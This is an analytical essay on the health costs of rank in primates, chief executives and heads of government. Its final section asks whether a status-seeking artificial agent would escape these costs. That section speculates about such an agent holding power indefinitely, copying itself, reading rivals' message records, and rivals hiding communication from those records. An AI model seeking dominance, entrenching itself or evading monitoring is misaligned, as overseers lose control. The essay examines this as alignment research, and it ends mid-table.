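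Some researchers doubt that the laws reduced hostile takeovers. Borgschulte and colleagues reply that the laws at least made chief executives feel more secure, and there are signs that those the laws protected stayed in the job longer. If expecting a challenge causes the harm, feeling more secure may be enough to reduce it.

A more serious problem is that a law could protect only people who were still in office when it passed. Those who had already retired because of illness never received protection, which could make protection look more beneficial than it was. The result held without people who had stepped down well before the laws, so this bias probably does not explain the whole benefit. Long service does not seem to explain it either, because the benefit came from roughly the first four years of protection and further years added almost nothing.

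### Industry downturns

Borgschulte and colleagues also studied what happens when an industry downturn makes the job harder. They counted an industry as distressed if its median company lost more than 30 percent of its stock market value over two years. About 40 percent of the 1,900 chief executives in this analysis went through such a downturn while in office.

These people had a 14.5 percent higher risk of death afterwards, equivalent to being 1.1 years older. The estimate was 1.5 years in a 2021 version of the paper, which used the smaller sample of 1,605. The researchers compare the newer estimate to smoking until age 30, which shortens life by about a year.

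The downturn result may be more reliable than the takeover result. In this sample, people who served longer as chief executive also lived longer, and they had more time to experience a downturn. This would tend to hide the harm of downturns but could exaggerate the benefit of protection from takeovers.

Money is unlikely to explain either result, since these people were wealthy enough to lose their jobs without hardship. The threat of losing the job is harder to separate from the amount of work. A downturn brings longer hours and decisions about layoffs as well as a risk of dismissal. Protected chief executives had less to fear from a takeover, but earlier research found that they also closed fewer plants and bargained less hard over wages.

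The causes of death do not show whether stress was responsible. Borgschulte and colleagues found a cause for only 493 of 1,247 deaths. Heart disease and stroke were more common among chief executives who had been through a downturn, as one would expect if it were, but the difference could be due to chance.

If chief executives took these health effects into account, they should have accepted lower pay in return for protection. The researchers calculated that pay should have fallen by 2.5 to 10 percent. Instead it rose slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant.

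### Estimating age from photographs

To look for earlier signs of harm, Borgschulte and colleagues collected 3,002 dated photographs of 453 people who were running large US companies in 2006 and used software to estimate how old each person looked. The software's developers had trained it on more than 250,000 photographs of people whose ages they knew, then adjusted it using 5,613 photographs of people whose ages human judges had guessed.

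James Donald, who ran Starbucks until the company fired him in January 2008, shows how the method works. He was 50.8 years old in a 2004 photograph and 55.2 in one from 2009. The software estimated his age at 53.5 and 60.5, so he seemed to age seven years in less than four and a half.

One pair of photographs proves little, especially since Donald was smiling only in the first. The researchers therefore compared chief executives in 78 industries that the financial crisis hit hard with those in 68 that it did not, measuring the gap between their apparent and actual ages before and after the crisis. If the gap grew by 1.5 years in the first group and 0.5 years in the second, for example, the estimated effect would be one year. This method removes the effects of fixed differences between faces and of changes in photograph quality common to both groups.

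Before the crisis, the gap between apparent and actual age followed a similar course in both groups. Afterwards, chief executives in the distressed industries looked about 0.8 years older for their age than the others did. The difference was 1 to 1.2 years in photographs from 2012 onwards.

Frowning can make a face look older, but chief executives in distressed industries were no more likely to frown in the photographs. This makes it less likely that the result came from newspapers choosing grimmer pictures of people whose companies were in trouble. The result also held when the researchers accounted for expression, lighting and grooming, and when they added 341 images in which software had made grim faces look happier. Editors are also unlikely to have kept choosing grim photographs years after the crisis.

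A study of Danish twins found that those who looked older for their age tended to die earlier, but looking older does not necessarily mean dying sooner. The people in the photographs are also a later group than those in the mortality analysis, so nobody yet knows whether the ones who seemed to age fastest will have shorter lives.

### The top of a company compared with its lower levels

All of these results come from comparing chief executives with one another. They suggest that more difficult conditions in the job shorten a chief executive's life, but they don't show that chief executives die sooner than the people who rank below them.

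Tom Nicholas compared the lifespans of executives and lower-level white-collar employees who worked at General Electric in the 1930s. The executives lived three to five years less, the opposite of the pattern among British civil servants. The Economic History Society's *Working to Death* suggests that the stability of the hierarchy may explain the difference. Fixed career ladders protect senior civil servants from being displaced by people below them, while corporate leaders have to keep defending their positions.

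The explanation is plausible, but this was one company, and it differed from the civil service in many other ways. Managers at the second level, just below the top, had the largest increase in mortality, according to *The Survival of the Royals* (Batinti, Costa-Font and Shandar, 2025). This resembles Kanyawara, where high rank was also stressful for the chimpanzees just below the alpha.

### Heads of government and runners-up

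*Do heads of government age more quickly?* (Olenski, Abola and Jena, 2015) compared 279 elected leaders with 261 runners-up who never held the office, using elections in 17 countries between 1722 and 2015.

Runners-up are a better comparison than the public because they usually resemble the winners in wealth, education and ambition, and they were also healthy enough to campaign for the highest office. The main difference should be that only the winners went on to govern.

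Olenski and colleagues counted how long candidates for head of government lived after their last election. Among the 380 who had died, winners lived 13.4 years and runners-up 17.8, a difference of 4.4 years. But winners were also 3.8 years older at that election, and adjusting for life expectancy at the time reduced the difference to 2.7 years (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 4.8).

A second analysis included the 160 candidates who were still alive. Winners had a 23 percent higher risk of death at any given time, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 52 percent, so the result is barely statistically significant.

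Winners and runners-up can still differ in ways that affect how long they live. In Britain, for example, early Labour leaders had often been miners or farmers, while Conservative leaders were more often aristocrats. Voters may also prefer candidates with traits associated with a shorter life.

Counting from the last election creates another problem. A runner-up often stops standing because he lost, whereas a leader who has won may stop because he is ill or dead. Suppose 100 leaders win at age 60, when men can expect 16 more years. Ten die before the next election, after an average of two years. The other 90 stand again at 64 and then live as long as other men of that age. Each of the ten falls 14 years short of expectation, and the 90 match it on average:

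average shortfall = (10 × 14 + 90 × 0) / 100 = 1.4 years

If 100 runners-up had the same lifespans but never stood again, all would have their survival counted from age 60 and would show no shortfall. The winners would appear to lose 1.4 years even though governing had done them no harm. The real bias is probably smaller, because many leaders retire for other reasons and some runners-up stand again. Olenski and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that leaders may be willing to seek re-election in poorer health than other candidates would.

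Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, said in Harvard Medical School's *Election Risk* that the results suggest the stress of governing may speed up death. But the study did not measure stress, so even if the difference is real, it could have another cause, such as less sleep and exercise.

### Outliving the public while losing years

US presidents live about as long as other men. HealthDay's *No Evidence to Show Shortened Life Span of U.S. Presidents* describes a 2011 study by S. Jay Olshansky, who tested the popular idea that presidents age twice as fast in office. The 34 presidents who had died of natural causes lived to an average age of 73.0. Men of the same age at each inauguration could expect to reach 73.3, and ageing twice as fast in office would have reduced this to 68.1.

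Olshansky left out four presidents who had been assassinated and four who were still alive (MinnPost, 2011). Two of the four living presidents, George H. W. Bush and Jimmy Carter, later died at 94 and 100. Including them would raise the presidents' average age at death by more than a year.

These figures are good evidence against doubled ageing, but not against a smaller cost. Nearly all presidents were wealthy or well educated, and such men usually outlive the public. The example below uses invented figures for three men aged 55:

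| Man | Expected age at death |
|---|---|
| Average citizen | 75 |
| Privileged candidate who loses | 80 |
| Similar candidate who wins, if the job costs him 3 years | 77 |

Suppose the average citizen dies at 75, and a candidate would die at 80 if he lost the election but at 77 if he won. The job would shorten his life by three years, yet he would still outlive the average citizen by two. If the job shortened his life by five years, he would die at 75, and comparing him with the public would show no effect.

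The choice of comparison group changes the results for real presidents. Borgschulte and Vogler (2017), in *Run For Your Life?*, cite two studies in which presidents died of natural causes about four years earlier than the candidates they had beaten. Both studies compare very few people.

Low mortality among members of parliament is even weaker evidence that the top job is harmless. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) covers politicians from 11 countries. Most politicians have the income and standing of office but never run a government.

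### Close elections

Luck largely decides who wins a very close election, so narrow winners and losers should be alike in health and background. Borgschulte and Vogler used this similarity to study candidates for state governor, the US Senate and the US House of Representatives. Their main comparison drew on 5,711 candidacies, far more than any study of heads of government could.

Candidates who narrowly won lived 2.2 years longer than those who narrowly lost, or 1.2 years longer after the researchers accounted for age and other differences. In the 2019 published version, Borgschulte and Vogler again found a gain of more than a year, with the largest effect among governors.

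Governors did not die significantly sooner when the job was likely to be more stressful, for example in large states, in states with shrinking populations, or when the opposing party controlled the legislature. In large states, winning an election seemed to lengthen life more than elsewhere, perhaps because the extra prestige outweighed the extra work.

Borgschulte and Vogler suggest that earlier studies found harm because they included candidates who won easily, and these candidates had shorter lives than narrow winners. Among presidential candidates, each ten-point increase in the margin was associated with 0.62 fewer years of life, though this was not statistically significant. The pattern seems too weak to explain the whole 2.7-year difference between heads of government and runners-up. A winner with 55 percent of the vote and a loser with 45 percent are ten points apart, which would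 account for about 0.6 years.

How the researchers measured survival may explain more of the disagreement. Borgschulte and Vogler counted from each election, whether or not the candidate stood again, which avoided the bias of counting only from the last one. Running a country may also be harder on the body than running a state.

The evidence for a much larger benefit is less convincing. *A response to Andrew Gelman* defends the claim that narrow winners of elections for governor live five to ten years longer than narrow losers. Gelman, a statistician, had reanalysed the data and reported the results in *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020). Using 311 candidates who won or lost by less than ten points, he estimated a gain of 2.4 years, with a standard error of 2.4, so the gain could easily be due to chance. He could get an estimate above five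 years by using only the 153 candidates within five points.

Gelman also objected, more broadly, that a few hundred people are too few to detect a realistic effect, which he thought would be a year at most. The same objection applies to the study by Olenski and colleagues, whose confidence interval implies a standard error of about 1.1 years, so only an estimate above roughly 2.1 years would have been statistically significant. If governing shortens life by one year, a study of that size could reach significance only by overestimating the effect at least twofold.

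### Status without a contest

Some people gain status without taking on a demanding job. *Mortality and immortality* (2008) compares winners of science Nobel Prizes with scientists who were only nominated. The winners lived about one to two years longer, according to Batinti and colleagues. A winner keeps the prestige of the prize without having to defend it. If prestige lengthens life and the pressures of office shorten it, the net effect could be a longer life for a governor but a shorter one for a head of government.

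Monarchs have a demanding public role but usually inherit it, much as female baboons inherit their rank. Batinti and colleagues studied royal families in 16 European countries from 1669 to 2022 and found that monarchs lived 5.2 to 7.1 years longer than both their relatives and the public. They suggest that a sense of control may turn the pressures of the role into a benefit. Part of the difference may arise simply because an heir has to survive long enough to take the throne, while a brother or sister who dies at 20 still counts among the relatives.

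## What the cases share, and whether the costs restrain the pursuit of rank

High rank is associated with more stress or worse health in some of these cases, and with less stress or better health in others. The table lists who is worse off in each case, the likely main cause, and the effect of an unstable hierarchy.

| Case | Who is worse off | Likely main cause | What instability does |
|---|---|---|---|
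| Olive baboon males | Low-ranking males | Harassment | High-ranking males lose their advantage |
| Mandrill males | Low-ranking males in stable months | Unclear | Reverses the pattern |
| Chacma baboon males | Unclear | Takeovers and fights | Shifts the pattern against high-ranking males |
| Amboseli baboon males | Alphas, and to some extent low-ranking males | Mate guarding for alphas, probably social threat for low-ranking males | Raises stress about equally at all ranks |
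| Kanyawara chimpanzee males | High-ranking males | Displays and other aggression | Widens the gap between ranks |
| Taï chimpanzee males | No clear difference | Uncertainty | Raises stress about equally at all ranks |
| Bearded capuchin males | Dominant males | Unclear | Leaves the pattern the same |
| Amboseli baboon females | All except the alpha | Possibly aggression from the female ranked just above | Not tested |
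| Students given roles | Managers who could lose their role | Threat of demotion | Managers lose their advantage |
| Chief executives | Those facing takeovers or downturns | Threat of dismissal, extra work | Raises the risk of death (no comparison with lower ranks) |
| Heads of government | Possibly election winners | Unknown | Not tested |

Male primates show four patterns in how rank relates to stress hormones when the hierarchy is unstable. In olive baboons and mandrills, the hormonal advantage of high rank disappears or reverses. In bearded capuchins, dominant males have higher glucocorticoids than subordinates, as they do in stable periods. Among the Kanyawara chimpanzees, the hormonal gap between high- and low-ranking males widens. At Amboseli and Taï, stress hormones rise by about the same amount at every rank.

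Upheaval did not help high-ranking males relative to low-ranking ones in any of the studies. It either left the gap between them unchanged or shifted it against the high-ranking males. The results for the students fit this pattern, since instability raised cortisol in managers but not in builders.

### How far definitions and samples explain the differences

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers defined instability. Suppose the second-ranking male overthrows the alpha on 15 June and no other ranks change. The studies would count these days as unstable:

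| Study | Unstable days |
|---|---|
| Mandrills | 1 June to 31 July |
| Amboseli baboons | 1 May to 30 June, if June's rank order already lists the new alpha first |
| Kanyawara chimpanzees | 18 May to 14 June |
| Taï chimpanzees | 8 to 22 June |

A sample from 25 June would count as coming from an unstable period in the mandrill and Amboseli studies, but from a stable one in both chimpanzee studies. The Kanyawara study therefore measured the build-up to a change in rank, while the mandrill study mostly measured the aftermath. If an alpha is most stressed just before he loses his rank, and his successor just after taking over, both studies could find more stress in top-ranking males, the Kanyawara study in outgoing alphas and the mandrill study in new ones.

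The studies also differ in which rank changes count as instability. If the eighth- and ninth-ranking males swap places, the four weeks beforehand are unstable by the Kanyawara definition, but the month is still stable by the mandrill and Amboseli definitions.

Upheavals are also more routine in some populations. *Life History in Male Mandrills (Mandrillus sphinx)* gives an average alpha tenure of eight months for savannah baboons, which include those at Amboseli. If every takeover makes two months unstable, takeovers alone would make a quarter of all months unstable, and swaps between the second- and third-ranking males would add more. Sapolsky's olive baboons had one unstable season in seven, and it followed a coup by six males. An ordinary swap at Amboseli probably threatens the males near the top much less than that coup did, which may be why such swaps did not change the difference between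 ranks.

The olive baboon and mandrill studies also covered very few upheavals, and the two largest studies, at Amboseli and Kanyawara, found no reversal. The reversal could still be real in mandrills, whose alphas sire an unusually large share of the young and so have more to lose, but it is not a good general rule for primates.

The cases also differ in stable periods, when cortisol was higher in low-ranking males among the olive baboons but in high-ranking males among the Kanyawara chimpanzees. Definitions of instability can't explain this difference. Sampling methods may explain part of it, because Sapolsky took blood from resting baboons, whereas the chimpanzees' urine also reflected cortisol released during displays. The rest probably reflects a difference in how males keep their rank.

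### Three ways a cost could limit the pursuit of rank

A cost could become a bound, limiting the pursuit of rank, in three ways:

- **Wearing down.** The strain weakens an alpha until a rival replaces him.
- **Discouragement.** An individual feels the strain and competes less.
- **Selection.** Over generations, males with too strong a drive leave fewer descendants, so the drive becomes weaker.

If alphas wear down, their condition should decline before they lose their rank. If strain discourages them, raising a male's stress hormones should make him compete less. If selection restrains the drive for rank, that drive should be weaker where high rank brings few extra offspring.

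### How long alphas last

The time a male spends as alpha varies enormously between species:

| Species | Time as alpha male |
|---|---|
| Chacma baboon | 5 months on average |
| Savannah baboon | 8 months on average |
| Mandrill (Gabon colony) | 24.5 months on average, from 1 to 96 |
| Rhesus macaque (Taihang Mountains, China) | 2.6 years on average since 2017, apparently longer before |
| White-faced capuchin | A few weeks to 18 years |
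| Mountain gorilla | Roughly 12 years |

The baboon and mandrill figures come from Setchell, Wickings and Knapp, and the macaque figure from *Succession Dominates Alpha Male Replacement in Despotic Rhesus Monkeys*. The capuchin range comes from *Dominance rank, facial morphology and testes size in male white-faced capuchins* (Chapoy, Alvarez-Garita and colleagues, 2025). The gorilla figure is an estimate from *Dispersal and reproductive careers of male mountain gorillas*, in which 13 tenures ended during 157.6 years of observation, or about one every 12 years.

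A healthy alpha can lose his position to a stronger male, so a short tenure does not show that he wore out. The best evidence of declining condition comes from Alpine marmots, large burrowing rodents that breed cooperatively. *Paternity and Dominance Loss in Male Breeders* reports that dominant males weighed 261 grams less in the year they lost their position than in the years before (95 percent interval 62 to 461 grams), a loss of up to 10 percent of their body mass. Dominant males were also lighter in groups with several mature male subordinates than in groups with one, as expected if suppressing rivals is tiring.

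But the weight loss may have come after the defeat. *Recognising depression in non-human primates* describes four mandrills that lost weight after losing the alpha position, possibly because they could no longer get as much food.

Meerkats provide evidence against gradual wearing down. In *Dominance loss and tenure maintenance in Kalahari meerkats*, males stayed dominant for an average of 12.7 months, with a median of 6.3. The researchers modelled how a male's risk of losing his position changed with t, the time he had held it:

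risk is proportional to t^(k − 1)

The estimate of k was 0.78, which means that the risk fell over time and was about 42 percent lower after 12 months than after one month (12^−0.22 = 0.58). If dominance wears males down, the risk should rise over time and k should be above 1.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the weakest males lose their positions first. Suppose half of all new dominants are weak, with a 20 percent risk of losing their position each month, and half are strong, with a 2 percent risk. The average risk in the first month is 11 percent. A year later, nearly all the males still in place are strong. Even if strain has doubled their risk to 4 percent, the average risk has fallen to about 5 percent.

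Alpha mandrills tend to lose their rank suddenly. In seven of the nine takeovers that Setchell and colleagues recorded, the old alpha died or was seriously injured. Nobody saw the fights, so it is unclear how often the new alpha was responsible. Alphas suffered 11 of the colony's 35 serious injuries, a large share for one position in a hierarchy of up to 20 males.

An alpha mandrill's tenure was shorter when he had more adult rivals and when more adolescents were maturing. It had no detectable relationship with his size or development, though the researchers had only a handful of tenures to compare. Males lost the position at an average age of 13.7 years, when a typical male weighed about 30 kilograms, slightly less than his peak of 31 or 32. The number of challengers therefore seems to matter more than gradual physical decline.

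Eleven of the 13 alpha tenures among the mountain gorillas ended with the male's death. Rivals deposed the other two males, one of whom had a badly injured leg. The alphas died at a rate of about 7 percent a year (11 deaths in 157.6 years of tenure). Being alpha could have worn them down and hastened their deaths, but this is hard to judge without the death rate for subordinate males of the same age.

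A male can also keep high rank after he weakens. *Responses to dying and dead adult companions* describes Rikinio, a Japanese macaque that was alpha for 17 years. In his last month he moved so poorly that he stayed near the feeding site day and night, but his rank remained clear. The second-ranking male did not attack him until about a week before Rikinio died at 28, and the alpha female took Rikinio's side. People fed this group, which probably made it easier for a frail male to keep his rank.

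The idea that high rank wears an animal down is most plausible for male baboons, whose alphas are short of energy and usually hold their rank for only months. Researchers could test this with the Amboseli samples by checking whether an alpha's T3 falls during his tenure and whether the alphas with the lowest T3 lose their rank soonest.

### Do stress hormones reduce the drive for rank?

Strain could also hold an individual back by making competition less attractive. The most specific version of this idea in people is the dual-hormone hypothesis, which holds that testosterone predicts dominance only when cortisol is low. Mehta and Josephs (2010), in *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance*, found this pattern in one study of leadership among men and women and another of competition among men. If high rank raises a person's cortisol, the cortisol should weaken the effect of testosterone,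 and the person should then strive less.

Researchers usually test the hypothesis with a model like this one:

dominance = a + bT + cC + d(T × C)

T and C are a person's testosterone and cortisol, in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect of testosterone is b + dC, so it depends on cortisol unless d is zero. Suppose b is 0.2 and d is −0.2. Each standard deviation of testosterone then adds 0.4 to dominance for a person whose cortisol is one standard deviation below average, and nothing for a person whose cortisol is one standard deviation above.

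Later research has given the hypothesis only weak support. *A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues, 2019) combined 33 studies of status, dominance, risk taking, aggression and psychopathy, with 8,538 participants in total. The interaction was in the predicted direction, but its correlation with these outcomes was only −0.061 (p = 0.026), so it explained less than 0.4 percent of the variation in them. The effect seemed larger for direct measures of status, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dekkers and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and flexible data analysis, both of which could make a small effect appear where there is none.

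A study would need about 2,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size. The average study in the meta-analysis had about 259, which gives it about a 16 percent chance. Del Giudice and colleagues (2019), in *Testosterone, cortisol, and status-striving personality features*, also got 16 percent when they used the pattern of p-values in published studies. They then searched their own data on 718 people, from seven studies designed to answer other questions, and found no robust interaction. This is a useful check because none of those studies had been published for finding a dual-hormone result.

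Experimental evidence is more favourable to the hypothesis. *The causal effect of testosterone on men’s competitive behavior* reports an experiment in which researchers altered the testosterone levels of 115 men before a maths competition. The effect on how the men competed depended on their resting cortisol and on cues to their opponent's status, such as whether the opponent had won or lost an earlier contest. But the researchers did not alter cortisol, so some other difference between men with high and low cortisol could explain the result. Allowing for several possible cues also makes the hypothesis harder to disprove.

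In *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (August 2026), Niazi still judged the interaction "not securely established". Niazi also cites an experiment in which winning a contest increased people's preference for high-status products without the expected testosterone response. The wish for status may therefore not depend much on these hormones.

High glucocorticoids do not stop alpha males from competing. Amboseli alphas have high glucocorticoids and still spend more time guarding females than other males do. At Kanyawara, the males with the highest glucocorticoids tend to display most. Strain could still make alpha males compete a little less than they otherwise would, but only an experiment could show this.

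### The corticosterone experiment

Hoffmann, McVicar and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in mice, reported in *Increased paternal corticosterone exposure influences offspring behaviour and expression of urinary pheromones*. For four weeks, they gave 16 males drinking water containing 25 micrograms per millilitre of corticosterone, the main glucocorticoid in mice. Another 16 males drank plain water. Towards the end of the treatment, they tested dominance by having a treated and an untreated mouse meet in a narrow plastic tube, where one has to give way. Each mouse faced four opponents, in 64 contests overall.

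By chance alone, each group should have won 32. The published test statistic, 30.25, corresponds to 10 wins for the treated mice and 54 for the others:

(10 − 32)² / 32 + (54 − 32)² / 32 = 30.25

This calculation treats the 64 contests as independent, which they were not, because each mouse took part in four. The difference is probably too large for that to matter. Body weight did not explain the difference, and females showed no preference for the untreated males.

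The experiment is good evidence that a glucocorticoid can make a male less dominant, but weaker evidence that it reduces his desire for rank. A mouse may also back out of a tube because he is afraid or weak. In addition, the treated mice received corticosterone regardless of what they did, whereas an alpha's own glucocorticoids may rise during contests that he wins. This difference could change how the hormone affects the brain.

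Hoffmann and colleagues cite other stress experiments, which had mixed results. Repeatedly restraining mice made them less dominant in the tube test. Separating young animals from their mothers made mice less dominant as adults in a competition for water, but made rats more dominant in the tube test.

The treated males' sons were also less dominant. The test statistic corresponds to their winning 35 of 112 contests against the sons of untreated males. The grandsons showed no clear difference. A father's stress can affect the next generation without a change in the genes, but an effect that disappears so quickly cannot gradually weaken a species' drive for rank.

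Males who have not reached the top show restraint more clearly. Adolescent mandrills spend less and less time with the group until about age nine, when they are most often alone. In the Taihang macaques, eight of the 11 new alphas had ranked second or third, and succession was the main route to the top. A male who waits for the alpha to die or leave avoids a fight he might lose. The risk of defeat therefore seems to restrain challengers, though there is little sign that the strain of being alpha restrains the alpha.

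### Why selection can favour a costly drive

High rank can greatly increase the number of descendants a male leaves. The top male in the Gabon mandrill colony fathered an average of 75 percent of the young born in a season. Chapoy and colleagues put the figure for alpha white-faced capuchins at about 80 to 100 percent.

In a hypothetical group with ten males and 20 births a year, the alpha fathers 15 of the young and the other nine males share the remaining five. A subordinate fathers 0.56 young a year on average, so he would need 27 years to match one year as alpha. If he could expect to live ten more years as a subordinate, he would father 5.6 young, far fewer than the 15 he would father by becoming alpha for one year and then dying.

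But if failure meant dying without offspring, his attempt would be worthwhile only if his chance of success were above 37 percent (5.6 / 15). Selection can therefore favour both a drive that badly harms a male's health and caution in males who are unlikely to win. This would fit the behaviour of young mandrills who keep away from the group until they are strong enough to compete.

The payoff from high rank also varies within a species. Alberts, Watts and Altmann (2003), in *Queuing and queue-jumping*, analysed 32 group-years of data on savannah baboons. Overall, higher-ranking males had more access to fertile females, but in some six-month periods rank did not predict access at all. This happened when a group had many adult males, when the males differed greatly in age, and when alphas held rank only briefly. If an alpha's exhaustion shortens his tenure, it also reduces what he gains from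 being alpha.

The timing of a cost matters as much as its size. Anderson and colleagues found that male baboons at Amboseli usually reach their highest rank between the ages of 7 and 12, which is also when many of them die. Damage that appears at 15 would affect only the few males still alive, most of whom would father few more young, so selection would do little to prevent it. If the epigenetic ageing of alphas reverses when they lose rank, as Ryan and Kuzawa think it may, the cost is even smaller.

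The same reasoning applies to people, since most heads of government have their children long before they take office. Even if governing makes them die two or three years earlier, in their seventies, this would hardly affect how many children they have, so it could not have done much to weaken the human drive for status.

Losing rank can also endanger a male's existing young, which gives him another reason to defend it. Newborn mortality among the Taihang macaques was higher after a new alpha took over than before. In Gabon, three of 22 nursing mandrill infants died after keepers replaced the adult males with two strangers, and one had what looked like bite wounds from an adult male.

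Selection does not keep the total physiological and energetic burden low either, because rank is relative. If every male in the group of ten trained harder and fought more, there would still be one alpha and 20 births. Each male would bear a greater burden, but the average number of offspring per male would stay the same. Yet a male who stopped competing would have fewer offspring than the rest.

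If selection shapes the drive in this way, it should be weaker in females, because a year at high rank can let a male father many young but cannot greatly increase the number a female has. Female chimpanzees fit this prediction. They rise mainly by waiting for higher-ranking females to die, according to Mongabay's *Female chimpanzees wait for their turn at the top of the social pecking order* (2016). Foerster, who studied them, said that females would "rather forgo a slight increase in rank than jeopardize their health." But the sexes differ in many other ways, and female ring-tailed lemurs do fight for rank, so the number of offspring at stake cannot be the whole explanation.

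Selection may also have made competition less taxing without weakening the drive for rank. Chapoy and colleagues measured photographs of wild capuchins and found that alphas' faces were wider relative to their height than subordinates' faces. They suggest that a wide face may act as a badge of status, a sign of strength that lets rivals back down before a fight. Consistent with this, males in settled capuchin groups rarely fight. But the study compared only ten alphas with about as many subordinates. It also measured each male at only one rank, so the wide face may develop after a male becomes alpha, as the bright red colouring of alpha mandrills does.

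### Competing despite the cost

Males of several species keep competing even when the danger is obvious. Male capuchins are sometimes severely injured or killed in contests for the alpha position, yet others continue to fight for it. Some male meerkats lose dominance and later win it again, in the same group or a different one. The defeated alpha mandrills that survived usually stayed near the top, ranking between second and sixth over the next six months. Only one became alpha again, and he did so by succession, so a serious defeat may end a mandrill's attempts to win the position by force.

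People at the top also show little sign of limiting their pursuit of rank. Leaders often run for another term, and the students who risked losing the manager's role performed about as well as those whose role was secure. Chief executives did not accept lower pay in return for protection from takeovers, even though that protection appeared to benefit their health.

This may be because the politicians did not know about the cost. A male baboon misses his meal immediately, but a politician who loses two years of life loses them decades after deciding to run. Researchers still disagree about whether winning office shortens life, so a candidate could hardly be expected to consider it.

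## Would an artificial agent that seeks status face these costs?

Alpha baboons run short of energy and male chimpanzees tire themselves with displays, but a computer program has no stomach, muscles or hormones. If an artificial agent (a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) had a human-like drive for status, it might compete for rank without these physical strains or any limits they impose.

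No such agent is known to exist as of late 2026, so the question is what would follow if one did.

### How a machine could have a status drive

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), contains the most detailed proposal. Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns in the same way as the human brain. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learning system, which learns to repeat whatever brings it reward. The reward function determines what counts as a reward. In people it consists of innate drives, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Programmers would write a brain-like AI's reward function in code and could put whatever they wanted in it.

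They could therefore include drives modelled on human social ones. Byrnes proposes that people have an innate "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant when a friend or an admired person feels good while thinking about them, and unpleasant when that person feels bad. Over time this produces a desire to be liked, to impress people and to get credit. It also leads to status-seeking and to pride in one's own good qualities.

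According to Byrnes's essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, social instincts come from genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus also starts the release of glucocorticoids, so the status drive and the stress response begin in the same part of the brain. But a programmer could give an artificial agent the drive without the stress response.

Byrnes's *Social status part 2/2* (2024) defines status as a shared, unspoken understanding of how much someone can lead without others pushing back. Leading means getting your way when preferences conflict, and it is zero-sum. If two people each want to make 60 percent of the decisions, at least one will be disappointed.

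Byrnes distinguishes dominance, in which others follow a leader because they fear the leader's anger, from prestige, in which they follow out of admiration. Nearly all the heavy bodily costs in male baboons and chimpanzees come from competition for dominance. Influential Tsimane men, whose position depends mostly on respect, had lower cortisol than other men. An artificial agent that sought approval would be closer to the Tsimane men than to an alpha chimpanzee, so it might avoid most of these costs even if it had a body.

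Byrnes warns against assuming that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in a machine, because human drives have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

### The argument from bodies

The case for expecting an artificial agent to seek status without limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Bodily costs limit how much status people and animals seek, gain or keep.
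2. These costs come from the body and not from the drive for status.
3. An artificial agent has no such body.
4. An artificial agent with the same drive would therefore lack the limit.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that bodily costs limit the pursuit of rank. Of the three ways a cost could limit it, only wearing the animal down had much support, and mainly in male baboons.

A body may not make an individual want less status, but mortality limits how long the individual can keep its rank. Most alpha mountain gorillas, for example, kept their position until they died. Software that its owners can move to a new machine has no fixed lifespan, so an artificial agent could in principle stay at the top for much longer.

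The costs come only partly from the body. In Knight and Mehta's experiment, cortisol rose most in managers who could lose their role, although they had no rival to fight and nothing more strenuous to do than other students. Their bodies were responding to a threat created by the rules of the hierarchy. An artificial agent in the same position would have no cortisol response, but it could still lose its role.

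Artificial agents also have limits. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes them, like human agents, as working with limited information, computing resources and time. They have to settle for an action that seems good enough because they cannot work out the best one. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent that runs out of resources cannot recover, much like an animal that starves.

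Even if all three premises were true, the agent would lack only the limits that come from a body. Other limits might still restrain it, depending on which costs of rank have a counterpart in software.

### The costs one by one

| Cost in primates | Nearest counterpart in an artificial agent | Could it limit the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hormonal wear | None | No |
| Wounds | Damage to files or machines | Only if nobody can restore a backup |
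| Ageing | None, though a newer model may replace it | Not by weakening it gradually |
| Energy | Electricity and computing time | Only if the agent has a budget or its goals include saving |
| Lost feeding time | Time and computing taken from other goals | Yes, though copies could help |
| Rivals and coalitions | Much the same | Yes |
| Uncertainty about rank | Much the same | Yes |

An artificial agent has no direct counterpart to hormonal wear, wounds or ageing. Running a program does not wear it out, and a backup can restore damaged files far faster than a baboon's wound heals. A company may retire an old model when a better one appears, but this is more like losing to a younger rival than ageing.

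Artificial agents also use energy, in the form of electricity, but their operators usually pay for it, whereas an alpha baboon goes short himself when he uses energy. Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer whom Willison (2026) quotes, writes that "work costs nothing to an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Cantrill argues that people look for simple solutions because their time is limited, but a language model has no need to save effort and will keep adding to a program.

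This comment is about software engineering, and somebody does pay for the work. But it is relevant here because the price of computing can restrain an agent only if the agent has a fixed budget or its reward falls when it spends more.

The feeding time that a male baboon loses while guarding a mate has a closer counterpart in an artificial agent. A program defending its position has less time and computing power for its other goals. But unlike the baboon, who can't be in two places at once, it can run a copy of itself to do the rest of its work.

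Making copies of itself would not entirely spare an agent the demands of seeking status, because each copy uses computing and rivals may be able to make copies too. An agent with a status drive also might not be able to trust its copies. If each copy wanted admiration for itself, the copies could become rivals, as the olive baboons did after their coup.

Competition itself produces the remaining costs. An agent's rank depends on what others do, and it cannot rule out that two rivals have agreed to act against it. It might watch its rivals more easily than a chimpanzee can, for example by reading records of their messages, but rivals that knew about the records could communicate in some other way.

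### Guarding a position against more challengers

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how competition could become expensive for an agent without a body. The agent has 100 units of computing a day. Sixty of these come with its position, so it would have 40 if it lost or gave up the position. Watching one challenger takes 4 units a day. Checking whether any two challengers are forming an alliance takes another 0.5 units for each pair. With n challengers, the daily cost is:

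cost = 4n + 0.5 × n(n − 1) / 2

| Challengers | Watching individuals | Watching pairs | Total | Left for other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
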